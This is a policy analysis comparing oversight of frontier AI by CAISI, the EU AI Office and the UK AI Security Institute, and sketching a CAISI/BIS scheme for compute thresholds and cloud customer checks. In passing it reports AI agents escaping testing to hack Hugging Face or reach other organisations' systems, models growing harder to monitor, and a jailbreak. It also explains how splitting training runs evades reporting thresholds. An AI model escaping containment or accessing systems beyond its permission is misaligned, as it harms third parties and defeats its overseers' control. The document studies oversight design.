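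NERC's independence would be much harder to reproduce. By law it is not part of the government, so the president does not appoint its board. Section 215 funds it through charges spread among electricity users, so it does not need a yearly appropriation from Congress. CAISI depends on Congress for money and on the commerce secretary for its director. If only CAISI could draft thresholds, a secretary who wanted none could tell it to stop, and BIS would have no power to write its own. FERC can order NERC to produce a standard, but BIS is unlikely to give CAISI an order that the secretary, who oversees both, opposes.

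Congress could avoid this by turning CAISI into a private body like NERC, but the AI industry is too small for that to work well. NERC's register lists 1,314 generator owners, and its voters also include organisations that own no power plants. BIS expected no more than 15 companies to exceed its proposed AI thresholds in 2024. If changes needed a two-thirds vote among 15 companies, six could block any of them. The same few companies would probably also provide most of the funding. An AI version should therefore keep NERC's public comments but not its ballot.

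AI developers also have less reason than utilities to police each other. A utility can lose power because its neighbour neglected a line, but a developer may suffer no direct harm when a competitor hides a training run.

CAISI should probably not copy NERC's power to fine companies either, since it still needs developers to hand over unreleased models voluntarily.

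## The European Union's AI Office and the UK's AI Security Institute

The European Union has put both testing and enforcement in the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Since 2 August 2026 the office has been able to demand documents from AI developers, examine their models and open cases that can end in fines. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests many of the same models but, like CAISI, cannot compel anyone to cooperate. It has far more money than CAISI and better connections in its own government. Comparing the three gives some idea of how much legal power adds to a skilled testing body, and how much such a body can do without that power if it has money and connections.

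### The 10^25 presumption and who can change it

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from things like cyber attacks, biological weapons or loss of human control. These developers must assess and reduce the risks, have outside experts test their most capable models, monitor them after release and report serious incidents.

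The Act presumes that a model has the "high impact capabilities" that trigger these duties if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. The 30,000 H100 chips that needed over three months to perform 10^26 operations would pass the European threshold in under ten days.

To contest the presumption, a developer must show from the model's capabilities that it poses no systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's online guide to the Act. The threshold therefore serves mainly to identify which models to examine first, and evidence about capabilities can change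 a model's classification. This is better than letting a rough measure decide everything, but the Commission needs people who can judge test results from developers with a strong interest in the outcome.

Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with better algorithms or more efficient hardware. It would do so by delegated act, which changes details of a law without a new vote to pass it, although the European Parliament or the national governments can block it. The Commission can lower the threshold or raise it, whereas the under secretary proposed in the FRONTIER Act could only raise the American one. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, but cheaper computing is a reason to raise it, because more unremarkable models will pass 10^25. The Commission can also add benchmarks to the test, which would make the threshold less important.

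### The scientific panel's alerts

Even in the EU, technical advice is partly separate from decisions. The AI Act set up a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, chaired by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. The panel advises the AI Office on how to classify and evaluate models and can send it a "qualified alert" about a dangerous one, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*.

According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 90 Alerts of Systemic Risks by the Scientific Panel*, the panel can issue an alert if it suspects that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" across the EU or meets the conditions for systemic risk. At least a simple majority of members (31 if every seat is filled) must agree, and the panel must give reasons, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*. After informing a board of national representatives, the Commission "may" then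 use its powers to investigate.

Article 90 does not oblige the Commission to act on an alert from the panel and sets no deadline for a reply, so it is weaker than the US transportation secretary's duty to answer the Safety Board within 90 days. The panel also cannot order an evaluation, but its alert is one of the grounds on which the AI Office can evaluate a model, a legal effect that a CAISI finding lacks.

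A vote among 60 outside experts also seems too slow for responding to a newly discovered jailbreak. The panel may have more influence by talking to officials. In October, members met Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, and warned her that many incidents might be going unreported, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. The panel does not seem to have issued a formal alert by early December.

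The AI Office has its own technical staff and a lead scientific adviser, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate, who helps with testing and evaluation. They work for the body that makes the final decision, because the AI Office is legally part of the Commission. Virkkunen is also responsible for building up Europe's technology industry, which gives her a conflict of interest much like the American commerce secretary's. However, members of the outside panel can disagree with her without risking their main jobs.

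### What the AI Office can demand

Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three powers that increase in severity:

| Provision | What the AI Office can do | When |
|---|---|---|
| Article 91 | Demand technical documents and other information | To check compliance |
| Article 92 | Evaluate a model, with access to it and its source code, using its own staff or outside experts | If the information is insufficient, or after a qualified alert |
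| Article 93 | Require a fix, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | If it finds a breach or a serious systemic risk |

Before either of the last two steps, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers to deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make the promise legally binding and close the matter. The voluntary American framework has no way to make such promises binding, so a company that promises the US government a better safeguard can quietly drop it later.

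The maximum fine is 3 percent of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fixed amount applies only to fairly small companies:

€15 million ÷ 0.03 = €500 million

Any developer with a turnover above €500 million faces the percentage instead. For Alphabet, Google's parent, Christoph puts 3 percent at over €9 billion.

Published accounts disagree about the maximum fine for ignoring a request for information. Christoph puts it at 1 percent or €7.5 million, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* puts it at the full 3 percent or €15 million. The higher figure is probably right, because Mondaq traces the 1 percent fine to a different article of the AI Act, which covers AI systems (the products companies build on top of models).

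The same distinction limits how the AI Office can check what developers tell it. Mondaq describes inspections of premises and interviews with staff, but only for AI systems. For models, the Office can ask for documents and run its own tests. In November a group of non-profits, researchers and members of the European Parliament complained that the Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, they want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute use and test results. So putting experts and enforcers in the same office has not, by itself, ensured that developers' claims can be verified.

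### From informal talks to formal requests

Developers had to comply with the rules for a year before the European Commission could enforce them. During that year the AI Office held "technical compliance dialogues" with them, and these remain the Commission's "first tool of choice" now that it can enforce the rules, according to its *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Most of the relevant developers had also signed a voluntary code of practice that sets out ways to comply. Those that sign can expect more trust and fewer questions than those that don't, of which Meta is the best known.

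In July, shortly before the formal powers began, OpenAI agents broke out during testing and hacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained access to three other organisations' systems. Both companies told the Commission before they told the public, according to a Reuters report cited in Financial Express' *Europe's stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, but that must be too late, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported them on the 26th. One set of requests asked about security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release.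 The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor taken part in the informal dialogues.

The recipients probably had to answer. Mondaq calls requests of this kind legally binding, but Mätzler reports that these were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq explains that a company may ignore a "simple" request about an AI system, though it can be fined for a misleading answer. These requests concerned models, which come under Article 91, so the title probably did not make them optional. No recipient seems to have refused. Virkkunen said in November that the companies had replied and that her staff were analysing the answers.

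On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions. It asked how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe and which models were involved, according to *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) in the Portuguese newspaper ECO. Uuk's newsletter reports that the Commission also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices, and about reports that new models are getting harder to monitor. Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press.

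The Commission may not have power over the incidents that worry it most. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes a dispute over whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. In Bot Mutiny's summary, Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry argues that the Act plainly does not apply to development and testing. An unnamed Commission official answered that the Office would not police the tests but could act once an escaped model affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The official's reading is sensible policy, because a hacked company suffers the same damage whether or not the model was on sale, but it is legally weaker because the Act exempts research and testing, and a court may have to decide.

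By early December the Commission had apparently not announced a compulsory evaluation, an order to change a model or a fine under these powers, which is unsurprising after four months. Christoph notes that when the EU's rules for large online platforms took effect in 2023, the Commission opened its first case within months but fined nobody in the first year. The Commission also seems to expect long cases against AI companies. Draft procedural rules would let any of six investigative steps restart the five-year limit for imposing a fine, up to a maximum of ten years, according to *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026).

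Staffing may slow the Office more than procedure does. The EU added 38 people to monitor AI companies, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026), but not all of them will be able to test a frontier model. Christoph describes the unit for systemic-risk models as small and cites a recommendation by the non-profit Pour Demain that the Office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. A revision of the Act has also made the Office responsible for products that developers build on their own models. A joint office has to hire lawyers and case handlers as well as testers, and a backlog of cases could easily take its technical staff away from testing.

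The power to fine also brings political pressure that a testing laboratory avoids. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law. CAISI's tasks include guarding against foreign rules that burden American technology. The AI Office can therefore expect little help from the American testers who know these models best, at least when it is preparing a penalty.

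### How the British institute gets its access

Britain founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2025. It is part of the government's technology department and has no power to regulate. At a summit Britain hosted in November 2023, leading developers agreed to let governments test new models before release, but the agreement is not legally binding.

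In return, AISI's staff try to break a model's safeguards before criminals do, and the developer can fix the weaknesses they find and mention the tests when it launches the model. AISI also has an agreement with CAISI to share research and testing.

The June release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shows both the value and the limits of this access. Transformer reports that Anthropic's system card for the two models, which describes their abilities and risks, lists several vulnerabilities that AISI found. OpenAI's equivalent document for GPT-5.6 does too, and neither document lists any from CAISI. Both developers published AISI's findings even though no law required them to.

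The published list does not show how much the companies changed before release. The testing also missed, or did not prevent, the narrow jailbreak that Amazon's researchers found in Fable 5 within days. The jailbreak isn't strong evidence of poor testing, since attackers can keep trying variations and testers have only a few weeks.

### British and American resources

The two published ratios of British to American funding start from different totals for CAISI. Transformer's figure of almost six uses $15 million for 2026, and the Associated Press figure of about eight uses the yearly $10 million without the loan:

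6 × $15 million = $90 million

8 × $10 million = $80 million

Both ratios therefore imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million a year. Neither article gives the amount in pounds or the exact budget year, and exchange rates could explain much of the difference between the two results.

AISI also has more than three times CAISI's staff, so by Transformer's figures it has somewhat less than twice as much money per employee. It could spend the difference on computing power, outside research or higher salaries, all of which matter for testing expensive models. If Congress gave CAISI the $20 million that the House bill would authorise, AISI would still have more than four times as much. The $100 million in the original draft would have put CAISI slightly ahead.

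AISI also has close ties to people who can use its findings. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, the part of GCHQ (the British counterpart of the NSA) that advises British organisations on defending their networks. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and in September 2025 the government chose a former chief AI officer at GCHQ as AISI's interim director.

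| | EU AI Office | UK AI Security Institute | CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to closed models | Can demand it, on pain of a fine | Developers agree to it | Developers agree to it |
| Who can act on a bad result | The Commission | The developer, or other British agencies within their own powers | The developer, or BIS if it chooses to |
| Resources in 2026 | 38 new staff; total for testing unclear | About $80 million to $90 million | $10 million, plus about $5 million from a loan |
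| Link to political leaders | Part of the Commission | Technology chief also advises the prime minister | Reportedly asked to report informally to a White House office |

The last row should also worry the British. A prime minister's adviser can make sure somebody reads a test report, but also knows when the government is seeking investment from the company that was tested. AISI has no obvious legal protection if a future prime minister wants its reports kept private. In June, CAISI lost its freedom to publish through a simple instruction, and ministers could probably do the same to AISI.

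### Money, position and legal power

Neither AISI nor CAISI can compel anyone, so legal power cannot explain why developers publish AISI's findings more often. AISI's greater funding and its position in government probably explain some of the difference. A larger team can test more models for longer, and a company has more reason to take a finding seriously if the prime minister's adviser may have read it.

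But the developers' documents are incomplete evidence. Anthropic says that CAISI also tested Fable 5's safeguards, so CAISI may have found flaws that officials preferred to keep confidential. The documents also show influence over companies, which is easier to gain than influence over a government that is deciding whether to restrict a model. Transformer reports that AISI feeds into regulation and works with other agencies, but British ministers have not faced a public dispute like the one over Fable 5 and had to choose between the institute's advice and a company's interests. AISI's good budget and closeness to the prime minister might matter less in such a dispute.

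The AI Office's August requests show that it could put formal questions to the more than 30 companies that had stayed out of the informal dialogues. Tripling AISI's budget would not have given those companies any reason to cooperate. Legal power matters most with companies that are uncooperative or little known, while AISI's record comes mainly from large developers that want good relations with governments.

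AISI may benefit from European law. The Act requires outside testing of very capable models, so developers that want to sell in the EU have a reason to welcome skilled outside testers. If the AI Office accepts AISI's work as part of the required testing, some of the access that developers voluntarily give AISI will depend on the threat of an EU fine.

### When a company has something to hide

OpenAI and Anthropic approached the Commission about the July incidents before the news was public. This is partial evidence against critics of voluntary testing, who expect developers to stop cooperating once a model does something embarrassing. But both companies already had a legal duty to report, and fines were only days away. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of Euronews, the AI Office sent its August requests because it found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient.

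A developer under pressure would probably do the same to AISI. Refusing all access would attract attention, so it would be safer to send a model later, allow fewer days of testing, or leave out a version that only its employees use. AISI would still have a model to test, so the public would see nothing unusual. The tests that developers have published cannot rule this out, because outsiders don't know which models AISI asked for and did not get.

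Compelling companies to disclose information would not fully solve the problem. Virkkunen said they sometimes do not know what their own agents have been doing, and they cannot hand over records they never made. Testers with good access might find the behaviour before the company does, and engineers are more likely to tell testers they trust about something odd that they can't yet explain.

Britain could make it harder for developers to withdraw quietly from testing, and AISI would not have to become a regulator. For each major release, AISI could publish whether it had access beforehand, for how many days and to which version. A developer that cut the testing from four weeks to three days would then face pressure to explain why. Parliament could also give another agency the power to order access if a company refused despite the embarrassment, with AISI's staff doing the testing. The company's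 engineers might become more guarded once that agency got involved, but by then the company would already have refused to cooperate.

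## A divided system for checking cloud compute customers, step by step

Proposals for checking who rents AI computing power usually give one office both the technical work and the enforcement. Egan and Heim (2023) gave an early and detailed example in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. They noted that American export controls stopped Chinese companies from buying advanced chips but not from renting them. They still opposed a complete ban on renting, because a cloud provider knows how much computing each customer uses and can cut it off at any moment, while nobody can recall an exported chip.

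### Who does what in the existing proposals

Egan and Heim's scheme would begin at roughly the compute used to train GPT-4, a leading model at the time. Providers would identify any customer that reached that threshold, trace its owners, ask what the computing was for, and report customers that matched "high-risk" profiles written by the government. Providers would not look at customers' code or data. They bill by the chip-hour, so they can calculate total operations from their invoices. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at 50 and 80 percent of the threshold, and a customer that reached the threshold without passing the checks would lose access.

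A new unit in the Commerce Department would design, run, update and enforce all this. It would consult BIS, NIST and the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury office that polices banks' customer checks. BIS would keep its power over exports, but NIST would not decide anything.

The Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act, which Mitt Romney and four other senators proposed in December 2024, also relied on a single office. It would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, with $50 million and a Senate-confirmed under secretary. The under secretary would have set customer-verification standards for cloud providers and chip sellers that dealt with foreigners, and received their reports. Developers would have tested their own models using an evaluation designed by the office. The under secretary could then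 have taken 90 days to review a model and forbidden its release, with an explanation.

The bill devoted one short section to the AI Safety Institute, now CAISI. It allowed, but did not require, NIST's director to advise the new office and developers, through the institute, on reducing risks. NIST would also have had to help with some of the standards, but the under secretary would have issued them. The Emerging Technology Observatory now lists the bill as defunct.

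Later papers mostly extend the duties of cloud providers. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews proposals for providers to report how much compute developers use and to restrict access when a developer breaks the rules. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that governments or an international regulator require the checks and inspect providers' customer records, usage logs and system settings. None of these proposals depends on separating the regulator from its technical experts.

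The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put a version of customer checking into force on 19 November 2026. Its rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), restricts exports of advanced chips to overseas data centres that rent a lot of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo, including China. It also formally repealed the AI diffusion rule, 18 months after a press release announced that rule's end.

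The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the November rule but did not write it. Its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets that unusual wording as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

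| | Egan and Heim | 2024 Senate bill | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | New Commerce unit, with industry | Congress, at 10^26 operations; the commerce secretary could only recommend changes | Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it; BIS issued it |
| Reports | Providers to the new unit | Providers, chip sellers, data-centre owners and developers to the under secretary | Exporters and data centres to BIS |
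| Checks | Providers check customers; the unit checks providers | Providers check foreign customers; the under secretary reviews models | Exporters check data centres, which check their customers; BIS reviews license applications |
| Penalties | The new unit, with BIS for export controls | Fines from the under secretary of up to $1 million a day; court action by the attorney general | BIS, with the Justice Department for crimes |
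| NIST's or CAISI's part | Advice | Help with standards; optional technical assistance | None mentioned in BIS's announcement |

### A constructed procedure

None of these plans divides the work between CAISI and BIS. The hypothetical procedure below combines parts of the proposals with the older arrangements for the power grid and aviation. It covers only foreign customers of American providers, and its numbers are illustrative.

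1. CAISI proposes a threshold of 10^26 operations, a method of counting them, and a list of signs that a rental may be a large training run.
2. BIS adopts the proposal as a binding rule within 30 days or returns it with reasons. As with FERC and grid standards, it cannot substitute its own figure.
3. Each provider identifies any foreign customer that orders, or gradually uses, a tenth of the threshold. Within 15 days it tells BIS who owns the customer, which chips it rented, for how long, and how the chips were connected.
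4. BIS adds together the reports that lead to the same owner, inspects a sample of providers' records, and asks CAISI whether suspicious rentals look like one training run.
5. If they do, BIS orders the customer to let CAISI test the model. CAISI sends BIS a written finding.
6. BIS lets the work continue, sets conditions, or orders the provider to stop serving the customer. It gives its reasons by a fixed date, and the customer can request a second test and then appeal.

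The second test and the appeal come from the Senate bill, which allowed 90 days for each. A developer that lost the original review could have waited about nine months for a final answer, and its appeal would have gone to the commerce secretary, the under secretary's superior. A customer in the constructed procedure should be able to appeal to someone outside the department. It should also be able to do so much sooner, because it may be paying for thousands of idle chips.

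BIS would need more legal power for some steps than for others. The 2024 proposal included customer identification, reports on foreign training runs and, according to Ankura's *U.S. Department Of Commerce Issues Proposed Rule Impacting AI* (2024), government inspection of providers' written identification programmes. A president could probably revive these requirements under existing emergency powers, but Congress would probably have to authorise BIS to order a customer to hand over a model. Abroad, BIS could perhaps make testing a condition of a license. It already attaches customer checks to licenses. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register required buyers of certain chips in China to screen for unauthorised remote users.

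The inspections in step four matter because banks largely ignored their reporting rules for over a decade when nobody enforced them. Egan and Heim say this changed in 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp increase in reports. As a guide to the cost, they cite FinCEN's 2024 budget of $229 million, with funding for 350 staff, which is nearly twice what BIS has for all its enforcement. BIS would need some funding for this work, but much less than FinCEN gets, because there are far fewer large cloud providers than banks.

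### One training run at two providers

Suppose a foreign company plans a run of exactly 10^26 operations and the rule applies from that figure upwards. The company rents 20,000 H100 chips from Provider A for the first half and 20,000 from Provider B for the second. At 40 percent of peak speed, each half takes:

5 × 10^25 ÷ (8 × 10^18) = 6.25 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 72 days

After the first half of training, the company copies the unfinished model from A to B. For a model with a trillion parameters, the files needed to resume training take up about 14 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit connection can move in a little over three hours. Egan and Heim expect developers to avoid splitting their work because training needs one large, tightly connected cluster. That is a good argument against running both halves at once, but this company runs them in sequence and has such a cluster for each.

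Each provider counts 5 × 10^25 operations, half the threshold, so a rule applied to each provider separately would require no report. Egan and Heim's 50 percent warning would go off at each provider just as it finished its half of the work. If the work were split evenly among three providers, the warning would never go off. Their paper calls this kind of splitting "structuring", after bank customers who split up cash deposits to stay below the $10,000 reporting limit. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) identifies the same weakness, since each provider's records cover only its own machines.

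CAISI has to work out what the aggregation rule should require, and BIS has to issue it, because only a binding rule can make providers report customers below the main threshold. With a lower reporting threshold of 10^25, the company would need at least 11 providers to hide the run by splitting it equally. A customer reaches that threshold after about 7 million H100-hours, which cost $14 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. Egan and Heim note that orders of this size usually go through a sales team, so the provider would normally already know a good deal about the customer.

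BIS also has to combine the reports. Egan and Heim propose that providers share information with each other, but competitors that exchange customer lists may break antitrust law. They suggest official guidance on this, and private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest. Sending the reports to BIS is simpler, and BIS can compare them with its own records of front companies.

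If providers report only after a customer has used 10^25 operations, BIS hears from Provider B by day 102 at the latest. The company trains at Provider A for 72 days and takes about 15 more to reach that threshold at Provider B, which then has 15 days to report. About 43 days of training remain. Quarterly reports, like those BIS proposed for American developers in 2024, might arrive after the company had finished the model and copied it abroad.

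At that point BIS knows that one owner has rented 20,000 chips twice, but not whether the company trained one large model, trained two smaller ones, or ran a popular chatbot. CAISI's specialists could look at how the chips were connected, how steadily they ran, and whether a large file left A just before work began at B. Without that help, BIS might cut off a company that had done nothing unusual, or accept a false explanation from one that had.

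CAISI would likewise need BIS's data. It might notice from the usage records alone that two jobs fitted together. But if the company had opened its accounts through two subsidiaries with different names, CAISI could not tell that the accounts had the same owner. And if Provider B were a foreign company that did not report to BIS, neither body would see the second half.

The counting method could matter even more than the threshold. Providers know how many hours their chips ran but not how efficiently customers used them. If CAISI told providers to count at peak speed, each half would appear as:

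5 × 10^25 ÷ 0.4 = 1.25 × 10^26 operations

Each provider would then have to report the customer even without an aggregation rule. But a provider would also have to report a customer whose real run was only 4 × 10^25. Failed runs and experiments also add to the total, and Egan and Heim estimate that a developer may use two to four times as much compute as the final training run needs. A rule for cloud customers therefore has to specify whether it counts all of a customer's compute or only the compute used to train one model.

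The November rule avoids much of this by measuring computing capacity instead of the total computing used. Its threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP), which BIS calculates by multiplying a chip's peak speed by the number of bits in the numbers it processes. This formula also solves the precision problem in BIS's 2024 proposal, because an H100 gets about the same score for 8-bit and 16-bit numbers. The threshold equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. If the company in the example were Chinese and both data centres were overseas, each half would be about 26 times the threshold.

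A Chinese company could still try to rent 700 chips from each of ten data centres. The rule adds up capacity across "linked data centers", which Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes as separate sites connected to work as a single pool. That clearly covers one operator with several buildings, but it is less clear whether it covers ten unrelated operators whose only link is the customer's own software. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises companies to comment on the threshold and on how BIS adds up capacity, and CAISI would be well qualified to help BIS answer those comments.

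### What CAISI and BIS would tell each other

Cloud customers worry about their business secrets, and providers worry about losing customers who value privacy. The Senate bill left the under secretary to set procedures for protecting such information. A divided system needs more detailed rules, because the data pass through two offices with different purposes. In the constructed procedure they could look like this:

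| Information | Who gets it | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' names, owners and payments | BIS | CAISI sees a code number for each owner |
| Chips, hours, dates and connections | BIS, then CAISI | Only for identifying large training runs |
| The model and the developer's technical notes | CAISI | BIS does not see them |
| Test results and the conditions of each test | CAISI, then BIS and the customer | BIS can use them in its decision |
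| Intelligence about a customer | BIS, and CAISI staff with clearances when it affects the test | The customer gets an unclassified summary where possible |

A code number would let CAISI see that two rentals belong to the same owner without learning who that owner is. CAISI's researchers could then judge the pattern without being influenced by the owner's nationality or reputation. But the code would not always hide a customer, since only a few companies rent 20,000 chips at once.

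The confidentiality ban in the House's AI Security and Innovation Act could prevent test results from being shared. Congress would need to clarify that the ban covers information companies volunteer, not the results of tests BIS orders.

BIS may suspect a customer because an intelligence agency has classified evidence linking it to a foreign army, even if CAISI finds nothing alarming in the model. BIS could reasonably cut off the customer anyway, but it should not present the decision as a technical one. If BIS recorded the intelligence separately from CAISI's test results, whoever hears the appeal could review the tests openly and the intelligence in private.

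The list of risk signs is awkward to publish for a similar reason. Providers need the list, and anything that hundreds of sales staff know will reach the people trying to avoid detection. BIS could publish the main rule, send the more revealing signs only to providers, and change those signs often.

### Changing the threshold quickly

Federal agencies normally publish a proposed rule, collect comments, answer them and then issue a final version. Congress has exempted export-control rules from this procedure, so BIS can move much faster. The November rule took effect on the day of publication, with 60 days for comments afterwards. In a system based on export law, BIS could adopt a new threshold from CAISI within days.

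Issuing the rule quickly left parts of it unclear. According to WilmerHale, data centres that already provide "significant" computing power to the restricted companies have 90 days to get a license, but the rule does not define "significant" for this purpose or identify the prohibition the license would lift. BIS seems to intend the 12 million threshold as the meaning of "significant". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) also finds it unclear which existing arrangements qualify for the 90 days. Comments before the rule took effect would probably have exposed these gaps.

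The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. The rule departs from BIS's earlier advice on cloud services, and Congress has not passed the Remote Access Security Act, which BIS had supported as a source of authority over remote access. If a court rejected BIS's new interpretation, it could strike down the rule and the fast procedure with it.

For customers inside the United States, BIS would probably need a different law and would have to follow the normal procedure unless Congress said otherwise. It could use that procedure once to adopt a range, say 10^25 to 10^26 operations, and explain how it would choose a figure within that range. CAISI could then propose changes within the range that would take effect after a short notice period. The Senate bill was much more rigid because it fixed the figure at 10^26 in the statute.

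### What a compute threshold misses

A threshold for training says little about how people use the finished model. Running a model costs about two operations per parameter for each token, a third of the cost of training on that token. Suppose a hacking group has a trillion-parameter model produce 10 billion tokens while it searches software for flaws:

2 × 10^12 × 10^10 = 2 × 10^22 operations

That is one five-thousandth of the training threshold, and no provider would notice it among its ordinary customers. Egan and Heim deliberately left this use of compute out of their scheme. That use matters more now that developers get better answers from a finished model by letting it work on a problem for longer.

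*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) doubts that dangerous work would stand out if providers watched for unusual patterns in how customers run models. It also doubts that providers could legally and commercially monitor the output of customers' models on the necessary scale. It reports that earlier critics found customer checks incompatible with privacy rules. That claim is too broad, since the November rule in effect requires such checks at overseas data centres, but the conflict with American privacy law is unresolved.

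The November rule covers both training and running models, except for systems that only recommend products or content, so a data centre does not have to work out which one a customer is doing. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) explains that the rule also applies when a data centre knows that, for example, a Singaporean customer is training a model for a Chinese company or supplying one to it. Data centres may therefore need to know who their customers' customers are, and many existing contracts give them no right to ask.

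Open-weight models may never pass through such a checkpoint, because people can run them on their own machines or with a small provider. *Beyond Training* (2026) concludes from several earlier papers that checks on cloud providers are necessary but not sufficient, because a system that covered only the largest providers would miss these models. CAISI can still test an open-weight model after release, as it did with GLM-5.2, but BIS has no customer to cut off.

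Better training methods weaken both kinds of threshold. At 40 percent of peak speed, 750 H100s need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, so the November rule is already far stricter than a 10^26 threshold for the companies it covers. But if better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability each year, then after two years 750 chips can produce in the same time what once took 3,000. Older or slower chips gain by the same factor, including chips too weak for BIS to control. Lowering the threshold would help for a while, but more and more ordinary customers would be reported.

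Compute is most useful for finding large new training runs early, while a government can still ask questions. The government should then use CAISI's tests to decide how worried to be about the resulting model. If a small model did surprisingly well in those tests, CAISI would have good reason to propose a lower compute threshold.

### Whether companies would stop cooperating with CAISI

The main objection to this hypothetical procedure is that it makes CAISI part of an enforcement system, so American developers may give it fewer unreleased models and share them later than they do now.

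The objection is weaker for cloud customers than for these developers. A foreign company that has split a run between two providers has probably never cooperated with CAISI, so it has little goodwill to lose. American developers would mainly fear that the procedure might later extend to them. Congress could reduce that fear by limiting compulsory tests to customers that BIS has flagged through cloud records.

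Separate staff would also help. One CAISI team could test models that developers volunteer, and another could test those that BIS sends. This separation is hard to maintain in a small office, because both teams would need the same few experts on biological weapons or hacking. A researcher who has seen a flaw in a volunteered model would also still know about it when testing a similar model from BIS.

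Limiting how BIS can use test data deals with that problem more directly. BIS could use results from tests it had ordered, but could use data a developer had volunteered only if CAISI found an imminent danger. In that case, CAISI would warn the developer and BIS at the same time. Developers would still take some risk by volunteering data, but the risk would be fairly small and predictable.

Requiring everyone to provide access, as the EU does, would give testers the models but would not make engineers speak candidly, so compulsory access is better as a last resort than as a replacement for voluntary testing.

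Even for flagged customers, BIS would have to require access to the model before training ends. Once the company in the example has finished training, it can copy the model out of Provider B's data centre in an afternoon and ignore any order to hand it over. During the remaining 43 days of training, CAISI could test only an unfinished model, which may do worse than the final one, so a reassuring result would be weaker evidence than an alarming one.

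### Giving both jobs to BIS

BIS could do all of this itself. One office would hold the customers' names and the usage records and employ the engineers who interpret them. It would not need code numbers or deadlines for replies from CAISI, and Congress would know whom to blame for a missed training run. This arrangement is better for matching cloud records because the work resembles financial investigation more than research. The 38 technical positions Kessler requested, if he gets them, could also include people who can recognize a training run.

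Testing models, by contrast, would require BIS to build a second laboratory, compete with CAISI for the same researchers, and persuade developers to show unreleased models to the agency that can fine them. BIS would also be setting its own workload, which would give it a reason to prefer a high threshold when it has too few staff. In a difficult case, it would have a reason to choose tests that support its position. If CAISI published its proposal, others could at least see when BIS had departed from the technical advice.

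Neither arrangement would stop the White House from taking over, as it did with the November rule, but a formal proposal from CAISI would leave a record of what the specialists recommended. If Congress can pay for only part of the system, it should start with BIS's engineers and the combined customer records, because CAISI cannot test a model that nobody has noticed.
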